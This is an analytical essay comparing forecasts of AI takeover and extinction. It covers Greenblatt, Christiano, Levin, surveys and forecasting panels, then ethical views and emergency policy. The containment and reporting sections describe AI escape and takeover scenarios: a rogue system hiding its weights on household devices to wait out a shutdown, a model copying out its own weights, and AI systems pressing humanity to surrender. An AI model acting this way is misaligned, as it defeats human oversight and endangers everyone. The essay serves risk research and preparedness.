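P(extinction from AI) = P(takeover) × P(extinction | takeover) + P(extinction from AI without a takeover)

Two forecasters can give similar probabilities of extinction through AI takeover for different reasons. Suppose one gives a takeover a 2% chance and thinks it would have a 90% chance of killing everyone, while the other puts these chances at 40% and 5%. Their estimates of extinction through takeover are 1.8% and 2%, but the first mainly doubts that AI could win, and the second mainly doubts that it would then kill everyone.

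### Greenblatt's estimate

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates the chance of human extinction given an AI takeover. He calls them "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. He defines takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power, excluding cases where they acquire it from people through deals they mostly honour. He defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years because of the takeover.

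Most of the risk in his estimate comes from industrial growth. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for instance because rival systems were racing each other. That leaves a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.80) that a slight motive exists and protects people. He also sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which reduces the 20% to about 15% and raises the result to 72%. Some AI systems might not want to expand quickly, which lowers the risk a little more. His final estimate is a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

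Greenblatt adds a 4% chance that AI systems cause extinction because they actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, he gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself does. Treating the three causes as independent gives

1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 22.5%

which Greenblatt rounds to about 25%. The causes are probably not independent, since an AI that cared about people would be less likely to kill them in any of these ways. But this hardly affects the total, which has to be between 19% and 23% however much the wish to kill overlaps with the other causes.

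In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects an average of 35% of people to die. The expected share of humanity killed is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

or about half. This is an average over very different outcomes, and Greenblatt isn't predicting that half of humanity would die. Half of the expected deaths come from cases in which everyone dies, and the rest from cases that leave survivors.

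The notes give no probability that a takeover will happen. As an illustration only, suppose it is 20%. There would then be a 5% chance of extinction through takeover, a 15% chance that humanity lost power but some people survived, and an 80% chance of no takeover. The 15% would include some terrible outcomes, such as the deaths of 2.8 billion people, which is 35% of a population of eight billion.

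### How much depends on one number

Greenblatt's result is very sensitive to the 85% chance that AI systems would have a motive to spare people. Since he expects systems without one to kill everyone, the remaining 15% accounts for his whole estimate of extinction from industrial growth.

When readers of the Redwood Research notes questioned the 85%, he explained it further. He put the chance that AI systems would care enough about people for their own sake to spare them at about 35%, and the chance that somebody else would reward them for doing so at about 75%. If these are independent, the chance of at least one motive is 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, close to his 85%. But the 75% holds only if the AI systems take such rewards seriously and nobody offers them more for doing something else with humanity. If there is only an even chance that both are true, the 75% falls to 37.5% and the chance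 of at least one motive falls to 59%. The chance of extinction from industrial growth, given a takeover, would then be about 41% instead of 15%.

One reader accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument but put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. With that number, Greenblatt's calculation gives at least an 85% chance of extinction. Their estimates of extinction from industrial growth differ by a factor of almost six because they disagree about this one input, which nobody has a good way to measure.

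In the later discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills most people, or does something as bad to them, from 25% to about 35%. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If this extinction estimate also covers industrial growth alone, the combined chance of extinction rises from 22.5% to about 32%. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction, such as whether it would include people surviving only as digital copies.

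### Christiano's figures

In 2023 Christiano published a list of guesses that kept death separate from loss of power:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| Most people die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future in some way | 46% |

All the figures except the one for takeover cover the 10 years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Christiano's 46% for a ruined future is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for deaths without a takeover, and 15% for mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia. The 46% includes a 20% chance that most people die, leaving 26%, more than half, for ruined futures in which most people survive.

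Christiano's figures imply that a takeover has an even chance of killing most people, which he defined as more than half. He said this probability was close to the share of people he expected to die, so his estimate of deaths after a takeover is about the same as Greenblatt's. He gave no separate probability for a takeover that causes extinction, but it would be below 11% unless every takeover that killed most people killed everyone.

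Christiano asked readers to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. The estimates are also more than three years old. In September 2026, according to Chivers, he warned only of "meaningful risk" "in the very near term" and gave no new number.

### Levin's 89%

John-Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, gives a much higher estimate of deaths. Levin gives superintelligence a 29% chance of killing everyone or leaving only a tiny number of people alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance of killing between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance of killing fewer than 1%. Levin says this means a takeover would, in expectation, kill about 89% of people.

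Levin doesn't show the calculation, but the figures fit if a takeover means any outcome in which more than 1% of people die, and if the middle group loses half its people on average:

(29% + 0.5 × 8%) / (29% + 8%) = 89%

On that reading, Levin's figure excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody, while Greenblatt's includes them. If such takeovers made up 16 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths given a takeover would fall to 33/53, or 62%. Much of the gap between 89% and Greenblatt's 50% could therefore come from different definitions of takeover.

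Greenblatt and Levin disagree about how likely intermediate death tolls are. Greenblatt thinks many takeovers would kill a large minority or a majority of people and leave the rest. Levin expects either few deaths or nearly total extermination. Levin argues that people who saw that AI industry was about to boil the oceans would fight desperately, so they would either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly.

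Levin also compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most of these accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison is weak because passengers are in the same crash, a few metres apart, while humanity is spread over every continent. The point about armies and hospitals is stronger, since a whole country could lose those protections at once. But it better explains how the death toll could rise from a few people to very many than how it could rise from 99% of humanity to 100%.

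Greenblatt and Levin also disagree about how rationally an AI would behave. In his calculation, Greenblatt mostly assumes that AI systems weigh what they would lose by sparing people, though he allows some chance of mistakes. Levin replies that when today's models defy people, they have often lapsed into a hallucinatory or consciously malicious character, and that a more powerful AI might likewise start killing people even if that badly hurt its own interests. If so, it would matter less how few resources it took to keep people alive.

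Levin's 29% covers both extinction and cases where humans survive as captives, so the implied chance of extinction given a deadly takeover is at most 29/37, or 78%.

### Surveys that join extinction to disempowerment

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The group surveyed them in 2023, so the answers record opinion from before AI agents became capable.

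Each researcher received one of three similar questions at random. The most general asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Another added "within the next 100 years", and the median was also 5%. The third asked about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The third probability can't really be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause the outcome. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the inconsistency shows how unstable such answers are.

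None of the three questions measures how likely researchers thought extinction alone was. Someone who answered 5% might have meant 5% for extinction and 0% for disempowerment, or the reverse. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges this, but cites some evidence that literal extinction accounts for a low share of the probability. Some respondents wrote in about other dangers, and AI researchers often seem to worry more about those. AI Impacts chose the broad wording to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity without killing everyone.

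*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also reports a separate question, in which researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that could do any task better than people. The 2,704 respondents gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. These figures don't isolate the probability of extinction either, because extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome.

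Critics of these surveys usually object that worried people are more likely to answer. The group wrote to about 20,000 researchers without mentioning risk in the invitation, paid many of the participants, and got answers from 15%. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI had the same 5% median on the extinction-or-disempowerment questions as everyone else. This is good evidence that a few activists didn't produce the median, though the 85% who didn't answer could still differ from those who did.

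Estimates can vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the most general AI Impacts question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40% to 60% band and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a mean of 16.2% among the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk, but the wording and answer format also differed slightly, and AI had advanced a great deal between the two surveys.

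In February 2026, organisers surveyed people attending a summit on existential security, most of them leaders or researchers in the field. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. These respondents know the arguments well, but many of them chose their careers because they already thought the risk was high. The estimates also combine extinction with disempowerment.

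In October 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about extinction and loss of control separately. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. At least a tenth of the sample must therefore have thought loss of control likely without thinking extinction likely. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, and someone who thinks extinction "somewhat likely" might mean 20% or 70%.

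### Tournaments and panels that separate deaths from extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophe and extinction separately in a tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, the participants included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events over short periods. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive.

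*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes together. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For AI alone, the experts' medians were 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, and the superforecasters' were about 2% and 0.4%. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median is crude, but it suggests that both groups expected about one in four or five AI catastrophes to end in extinction. They disagreed much more about how likely a catastrophe was.

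Individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. Even without the lowest and highest 5% of answers, the estimated probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, to see whether argument would bring their views closer. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart, and that neither group moved much. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but expected one of the best they found to narrow the gap by only about one point. They were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next 1,000 years.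 The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon things could go wrong and how badly.

The institute's newest figures come from a panel that it surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

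| Catastrophe from AI | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, so AI accounts for most of the danger. Experts who gave higher or lower figures disagreed partly about whether smaller disasters would come first and lead governments to act.

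An overall estimate depends on how likely each scenario is. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance, slow progress 28%, and a middle scenario the rest. A reader argued that the institute had misreported the answers to this question. If the figures are right, and the risk in the middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be about 4% to 8%. The panel answered before the attack on Hugging Face and before the wave of AI results in mathematics later in 2026, which could have made rapid progress seem more likely.

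The newest published highlights give figures for catastrophe but not for extinction. A billion deaths would count as a catastrophe whether an AI caused them itself or terrorists caused them with AI's help. An AI that took permanent power without killing anyone would not count, and neither would a ruler that slowly reduced the population by preventing births. The table therefore can't show how likely people are to survive a takeover.

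Members of the public on the same panel gave a median chance of only 35% that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Yet more than half of the Americans in the YouGov poll considered it likely that AI would destroy humanity. The samples and periods differ, but probably not enough to explain this contrast. Many people may say "likely" to express worry, but become much more cautious when asked for a percentage and a date.

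### Estimates from past events

Another method is to look at how often similar events have turned out badly. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) does this with comparisons that include the arrival of humans among other species, earlier inventions, and known threats such as asteroids. Its average estimate of the chance that superhuman AI causes extinction by 2070 is between 0.03% and 4%, depending on how one combines the comparisons. Its average estimate of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control is 16% to 26%. The second range is not a probability of takeover, but it supports the view that people could lose a great deal of power without dying out.

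The comparison with earlier inventions shows how much these estimates depend on assumptions. No invention has caused human extinction, but that doesn't prove the chance is zero. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical assumption that works like having already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After n dangerous inventions that people survived, the estimated chance that the next one kills everyone is

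0.5 / (n + 1)

The estimated probability is about 6% if one counts seven dangerous inventions in the past, and 0.6% if one counts 81. The result therefore depends heavily on which inventions count as dangerous, and some cases, such as dynamite, are debatable. The historical record is also subject to selection bias, because nobody would be left to count an invention that had killed everyone.

The comparison with other species gives a higher figure, averaging nearly 7% for the share of species that died out because of a much more intelligent newcomer. Freitas-Groff notes that biological extinctions may have different causes from extinction by AI, and presents the estimates as a starting point that people should adjust in light of other arguments.

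### What the numbers are good for

Nobody can check these forecasts against a record of past takeovers. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and their skill may not extend to forecasts about 2100. Researchers who build AI systems know more about them, but that doesn't make them experts on whether survivors could hide from drones.

People's estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In an experiment that AI Impacts discusses, Karger and colleagues first showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These people's estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that people who have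 thought a lot about advanced AI don't give lower numbers than others. One experiment shouldn't overturn every survey. But if someone has never tried to tell a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-10,000 risk, their single answer of 1% or 5% is very weak evidence about which is correct.

Even people who study the subject professionally may be using the wrong list of outcomes. One researcher who responded to Christiano with a similar set of guesses gave a 33% chance that events would not fit any of the categories very well.

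The estimates are more useful for checking whether a person's views are consistent. For example, Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. If all of that risk came from takeovers, and a quarter of takeovers caused extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, a takeover would have to be more than 40% likely. If 78% of takeovers caused extinction, the most Levin's figures allow, a takeover would only have to be more than about 13% likely. Greenblatt's figure also includes extinctions that take up to 300 years, so for extinction within a decade, a takeover would have to be even more likely than 40%. Somebody who accepts both Hubinger's and Greenblatt's estimates therefore has to believe that a takeover in the next few years is quite probable, or that AI could kill everyone in other ways.

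Comparisons between one group's estimates are more trustworthy than the estimates themselves. The 2026 panel's experts may be far off about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, but they gave a figure five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress, which shows that they consider speed important. Surveys could use the same method for survival by asking each person for the chance of a takeover, then the chance that a takeover would kill most people, and finally the chance that it would kill everyone.

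## Whether the difference matters for ethics and policy

Someone with separate estimates for takeover and extinction still has to decide how much worse it would be for everyone to die than to live under AI rule. People who agree on all the facts can disagree about this, depending on whether they care mainly about people alive today or about the long future, and on whether they also count the wellbeing of AI systems.

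### People alive today

Extinction would cut short the lives of the eight billion people alive today, while comfortable AI rule would take away their influence over civilisation, which most of them have very little of now. Philosophers call a view that considers only the interests of existing people "person-affecting". The best argument for it is that a harm has to be a harm to somebody. A woman who dies at 30 is harmed because she loses decades of life, but a child who is never conceived doesn't exist to be harmed.

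Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what this view implies about building superintelligence. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

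(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

The formula has no place for people who survive under AI rule, but it is easy to add them. Let x be the chance of a takeover, and suppose that a quarter of takeovers kill everyone, as Greenblatt estimates, while the rest let people live out their usual 40 years:

(1 − x) × 1,400 + x × 0.75 × 40 > 40

The table gives the highest acceptable chance of a takeover under both assumptions, and also if success would extend life expectancy from 40 years to only 60.

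| Life expectancy after success | If every takeover kills everyone | If a quarter of takeovers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |

The prospect of surviving under AI rule doubles the risk worth taking if medical progress is modest, but hardly changes it if progress is spectacular. This is because survivors who got none of the new medicine would lose almost as many years of life as people who died. Survival would matter more if the AI rulers shared the medicine, so its value to people alive today depends heavily on how the rulers would treat them.

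In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. A deeper problem is that the view ignores everyone born later. Suppose somebody had offered the people of 1300 an elixir with a 90% chance of killing them all and a 10% chance of giving them 1,400 years each. Drinking it would have raised their life expectancy to 140 years, so by this reasoning they should have drunk it, and humanity would probably have ended. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

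### The long future

In his earlier work, Bostrom cared most about future generations, as Ord does in *The Precipice*. Under their definitions, permanent disempowerment can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. The best argument for treating it as nearly as bad as extinction is how much humanity would lose. If 4 billion galaxies are within reach, each with 100 billion stars, people confined to one star would lose all but one part in 4 × 10^20 of what they might have had, and extinction would add only that last part to the loss.

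However, this assumes that the disempowerment is permanent, and survivors might regain power. Even a 1% chance of recovery would preserve 1% of the expected value of the long future, which on this view is worth far more than eight billion lives. People who care mainly about the long future therefore have a strong reason to prefer survival to extinction whenever they are unsure that AI rule would last.

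The final premise of Joseph Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is that the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts that someone optimistic about what the AI systems would do with the future could deny this. The systems might, for example, be conscious and enjoy their existence, or partly share human values. Ord's definition allows for such optimism because he says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people create.

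### A future run by AI systems

Matthew Barnett defends a version of that optimism in *The standard case for delaying AI*. An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave an empty planet, but AI systems that replaced people could build a civilisation across many galaxies. A utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, has no reason in principle to care whether humans or machines enjoy it. Barnett thinks people who treat replacement by AI as equivalent to the asteroid are favouring their own species, and he compares such replacement to each human generation dying and making room for the next.

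Barnett still thinks it would be terrible for the people then alive if AI killed them, but that disempowerment without deaths might be no loss at all. Morgan Luck has reached a similar conclusion about the survivors in a paper cited by *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). The title of Luck's paper suggests that domination by a friendly super-AI "might not be so bad".

One reader replied that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as a human one. Barnett answered that it could be worth much more or much less, and that without evidence people should suspend judgement. But suspending judgement is a poor reason to risk losing control irreversibly. Humans can keep control while they study whether AI systems are conscious, and hand over power later if that seems right. If they lose control first, they can't take it back even if the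 machines turn out to feel nothing.

Greenblatt said a similar argument misses the considerations that matter most to utilitarians who care about the long-term future. He thinks these utilitarians should still want to keep unaligned AI from controlling resources.

### Decisions that depend on the death toll

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that moderate disagreements about deaths from an AI takeover shouldn't change most people's actions much. Someone who lowers their estimate of the chance that a takeover would cause extinction from 90% to 10% should still mostly try to prevent takeovers, because that prevents both the deaths and the loss of power.

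Suppose the chance of a takeover is 20% and a government can afford only one of two programmes. One lowers the chance to 19%. The other leaves it at 20% but makes a takeover five percentage points less likely to kill everyone.

| Chance that a takeover kills everyone | Extinction risk removed by preventing takeovers | Extinction risk removed by making takeovers less deadly |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 points | 1 point |
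| 90% | 0.9 points | 1 point |

Someone who cares only about extinction should clearly prefer the second programme in the first row, but would be nearly indifferent in the second row. Someone who cares about who controls the long future would probably choose prevention in both rows. Greenblatt's advice is therefore sound as long as there are few good ways to make takeovers less deadly without also preventing them.

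Moral views affect how long AI development should wait much more than any dispute about how many people a takeover would kill could. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of humanity. If superintelligence could have saved them all, then for people alive today a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A patient person who values the whole reachable universe loses only about 1 part in 5 billion of it by waiting a year, so a reduction in risk nearly 40 million times smaller would justify the delay.

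In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research can lower the risk over time. The best delay for existing people is usually less than ten years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. Under many of the assumptions he tries, he favors reaching advanced AI quickly and pausing briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

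### Recovering from a contained incident

Suppose people have contained a rogue AI system by shutting down data centres, networks and part of the power grid. Gruetzemacher warns that they can't simply switch everything back on, because the system might have split its weights among thousands of household devices and left a small program there to monitor the news for signs that the restrictions were ending. People need to remove the threat first, and meanwhile the shutdown may be killing patients and cutting off food deliveries.

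Officials might have to decide whether to keep the power off for another week. Suppose this would kill 50,000 people but lower the chance of a takeover by 0.1 percentage points. If a takeover would kill half of humanity, the extra week would prevent 4 million deaths on average, so even someone who counted only present lives should keep the power off. If a takeover would kill only one person in 200, the week would prevent 40,000 deaths on average and cause 50,000, so that person should restore the power. Someone focused on the long future might keep it off either way. Whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of humanity therefore doesn't change the decision here, but a much lower death toll could.

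Gruetzemacher suggests using drastic measures when an incident is doing roughly as much damage as the measures would. This rule works for a program that is destroying hospital records, but it would fail against an AI system that waited to do visible damage until nobody could stop it. A government that measured the danger only by deaths would act too late against such a system. Gruetzemacher partly allows for this by reserving the most extreme step, a widespread shutdown of power and production, for cases where human disempowerment is imminent.

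Gruetzemacher also wants to judge a recovery by both its speed and whether people can still change course afterwards. A country could restore its grid quickly by giving another AI system permanent control of it. That might save lives in the short run but make a second loss of control much harder to reverse. RAND researcher Michael Vermeer's idea of building an AI to hunt down the rogue one involves the same trade-off, because that AI would probably need to be just as unconstrained, according to Gruetzemacher.

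### Reserves, shelters and bargains

Food reserves would reduce deaths during a shutdown, and leaders who knew that people could eat would be more willing to order one in time. Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, although no state has acted on their findings. Gruetzemacher adds that good preparation might deter an AI system by making its plans less certain to work. That seems possible, but the system might instead try to disable the shutdown switches first.

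Shelters are most useful if a takeover fails. If a rogue AI released a plague and people then defeated the AI, the survivors in shelters could help to rebuild, which matters both to them and to humanity's long-term future. If the AI won, it could take its time searching for the shelters. Spending on shelters would then give the people inside some extra years, but probably no influence over what happened next.

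The two aims conflict most sharply in bargaining. Suppose powerful AI systems offer to let everyone live out an ordinary life in return for a peaceful surrender, and that if people refuse, they have a 50% chance of keeping control and a 50% chance of all dying. Someone who only wanted today's people to live out ordinary lives should accept if the promise is credible, while someone focused on the long future should refuse. Deals made earlier, rewarding an AI system for revealing its aims and not seeking power, would avoid this conflict.

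The two groups also disagree about measures against a slow loss of human influence. Suppose AI doctors save more patients than human doctors do, but a law keeps human doctors in charge so that society doesn't lose the skill. Someone who counts present lives would reject the law unless, like Critch, they expected the slow loss of influence to end in mass death. Someone who counts the long future might accept some extra deaths to keep people capable of running their own institutions.

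Gruetzemacher treats this slow loss as an accidental loss of control and recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents, similar to the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. Circuit breakers suit a failure that spreads in minutes, but they are a poor fit for a loss that takes 20 years, because there may be no day on which anything unusual happens. Regular checks on whether staff can still do the work without AI would be more likely to catch it.

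### Emergency plans

A government can prepare for an emergency without settling these moral questions. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that governments and companies had no common way to analyse a loss of control and no clear threshold for treating one as an emergency. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and models may behave differently during tests.

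They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on warning signs, and that governments share information and track computing resources. Developers should write down who must act when a warning sign appears, rehearse the response, and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. Governments should also consider making incident reports mandatory, protect employees who speak out, and help secure model weights against theft.

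The events of 2026 support much of this. OpenAI's staff saw a warning before the attack on Hugging Face but let the test continue, and the company later reported the Medicare breach to an address meant for tips from the public. A rehearsed plan and an agreed contact might have prevented both mistakes. Jackson (2026), also writing for RAND, says in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting feature of life, and wants resilience to be a core part of national AI strategy.

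### Reporting duties

California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers of the most capable models 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for a first report:

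| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

If a model copied itself to outside computers and hurt nobody, the Code's five-day reporting deadline would apply. In California, the categories for stolen weights and loss of control cover only incidents that cause death or injury, so the developer might not have to report it. The European rule is better suited to a danger that could become irreversible before it hurts anyone.

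OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it. California's 15-day reporting limit would have cut that delay roughly in half, but it probably didn't apply because nobody was hurt. Even if it had, the report would have gone to an office in California, not to the Australians whose website was vulnerable.

China has also begun to plan for AI emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Chinese authorities classify AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee issued a guide in September 2025 on responding to emergencies in generative AI services.

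### Who benefits from extinction warnings

Marcus thinks a decade of talk about extinction has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors "toss in billions more" whenever they hear that AI could kill everyone. He calls this concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. He adds that the people giving the warnings have raised perhaps a billion dollars for their own work without demonstrating a solution to the core safety problem.

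Other critics also see a financial motive behind the warnings. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that they can advertise the technology's extraordinary power. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) says that stories of escaping agents impress investors, and that the companies themselves pose the greater threat, above all to the environment.

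Ball is more concerned with who gets to define the problem. He objects that journalists assume the people who build AI know best, and that the industry has exploited old stories about intelligent machines to set the terms of the debate. In his view, arguing over whether the probability is 1% or 10% concedes too much. His warning about relying on insiders is fair, but the probability still matters to anyone deciding what to do.

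Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. He believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. This belief is weak, because an AI could understand why people value their lives and still not care. He also believes that people would have friendly AI systems to help them fight back, but that depends on those systems being about as powerful as the hostile one.

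The simplest reply to these critics is that people who expect extinction should say so. A researcher who sincerely puts the chance above 10% would be hiding something very important by staying quiet, even if speaking out raised an employer's share price. Coxon wrote that the warnings are "not a marketing stunt", and that executives often sound calmer in the press than in private. Marcus himself credits Coxon with revealing what people inside the companies think, and accepts that at least some of those people are sincere.

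The sales-pitch theory also fits some warnings better than others. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, so they are unlikely to be trying to attract investment in it. An executive who warns of extinction while raising money to build the technology deserves more suspicion. But Marcus offers no comparison showing that investors put in more money because of the warnings, and they had other reasons to invest, including the companies' fast-growing revenue.

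The warnings may also have led to some regulation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) says that expert warnings in 2023 triggered rapid political action, including an international network of government AI safety institutes. But ChatGPT's success had already drawn politicians' attention to AI, so the order of events alone doesn't prove that the warnings caused this action. Even Marcus, according to Moriarty, considers companies' self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks insufficient.

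Warnings about AI are more useful when people say exactly what they expect. Someone who puts permanent loss of control at 40% and extinction at 10% should give both numbers. Saying only that "AI could kill us all" leaves out the larger risk and lets critics dismiss the whole warning by arguing that some people would survive.

### Whether the warnings crowd out present harms

People often complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

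In the first experiment, the extinction stories raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and of its ability to cause present harms by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, where participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

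These experiments are good but narrow. They measured reactions to a handful of headlines in 2024, and years of repeated warnings could have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says they are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

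*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found little support for the argument that attention to extinction distracts from present harms, partly because attention to both had in some cases grown together. But attention to present harms might have grown even faster without the extinction debate.

Polls suggest many people hold both worries. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research poll, dated the day after Coxon's resignation, in which 64% thought advanced AI would probably threaten humanity's survival eventually and 80% expected extensive job losses within ten years. Blue Rose is aligned with the Democratic Party, and a technology think tank has criticised its AI polls for asking leading questions, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

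Longer arguments can change people's estimates considerably. In the Harvard survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate of the risk among 89 people rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The share who wanted the risk to be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%. Soares also coauthored the survey. He and his coauthor didn't ask whether people had become less worried about present harms.

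To find out whether the warnings affect institutions, researchers would have to track budgets, staff and legislation over several years. If a regulator moved ten investigators from biased hiring software to rogue agents, job applicants would lose out even if every voter still cared about bias. If the warnings persuaded a parliament to pay for ten more investigators, the regulator could work on both problems.
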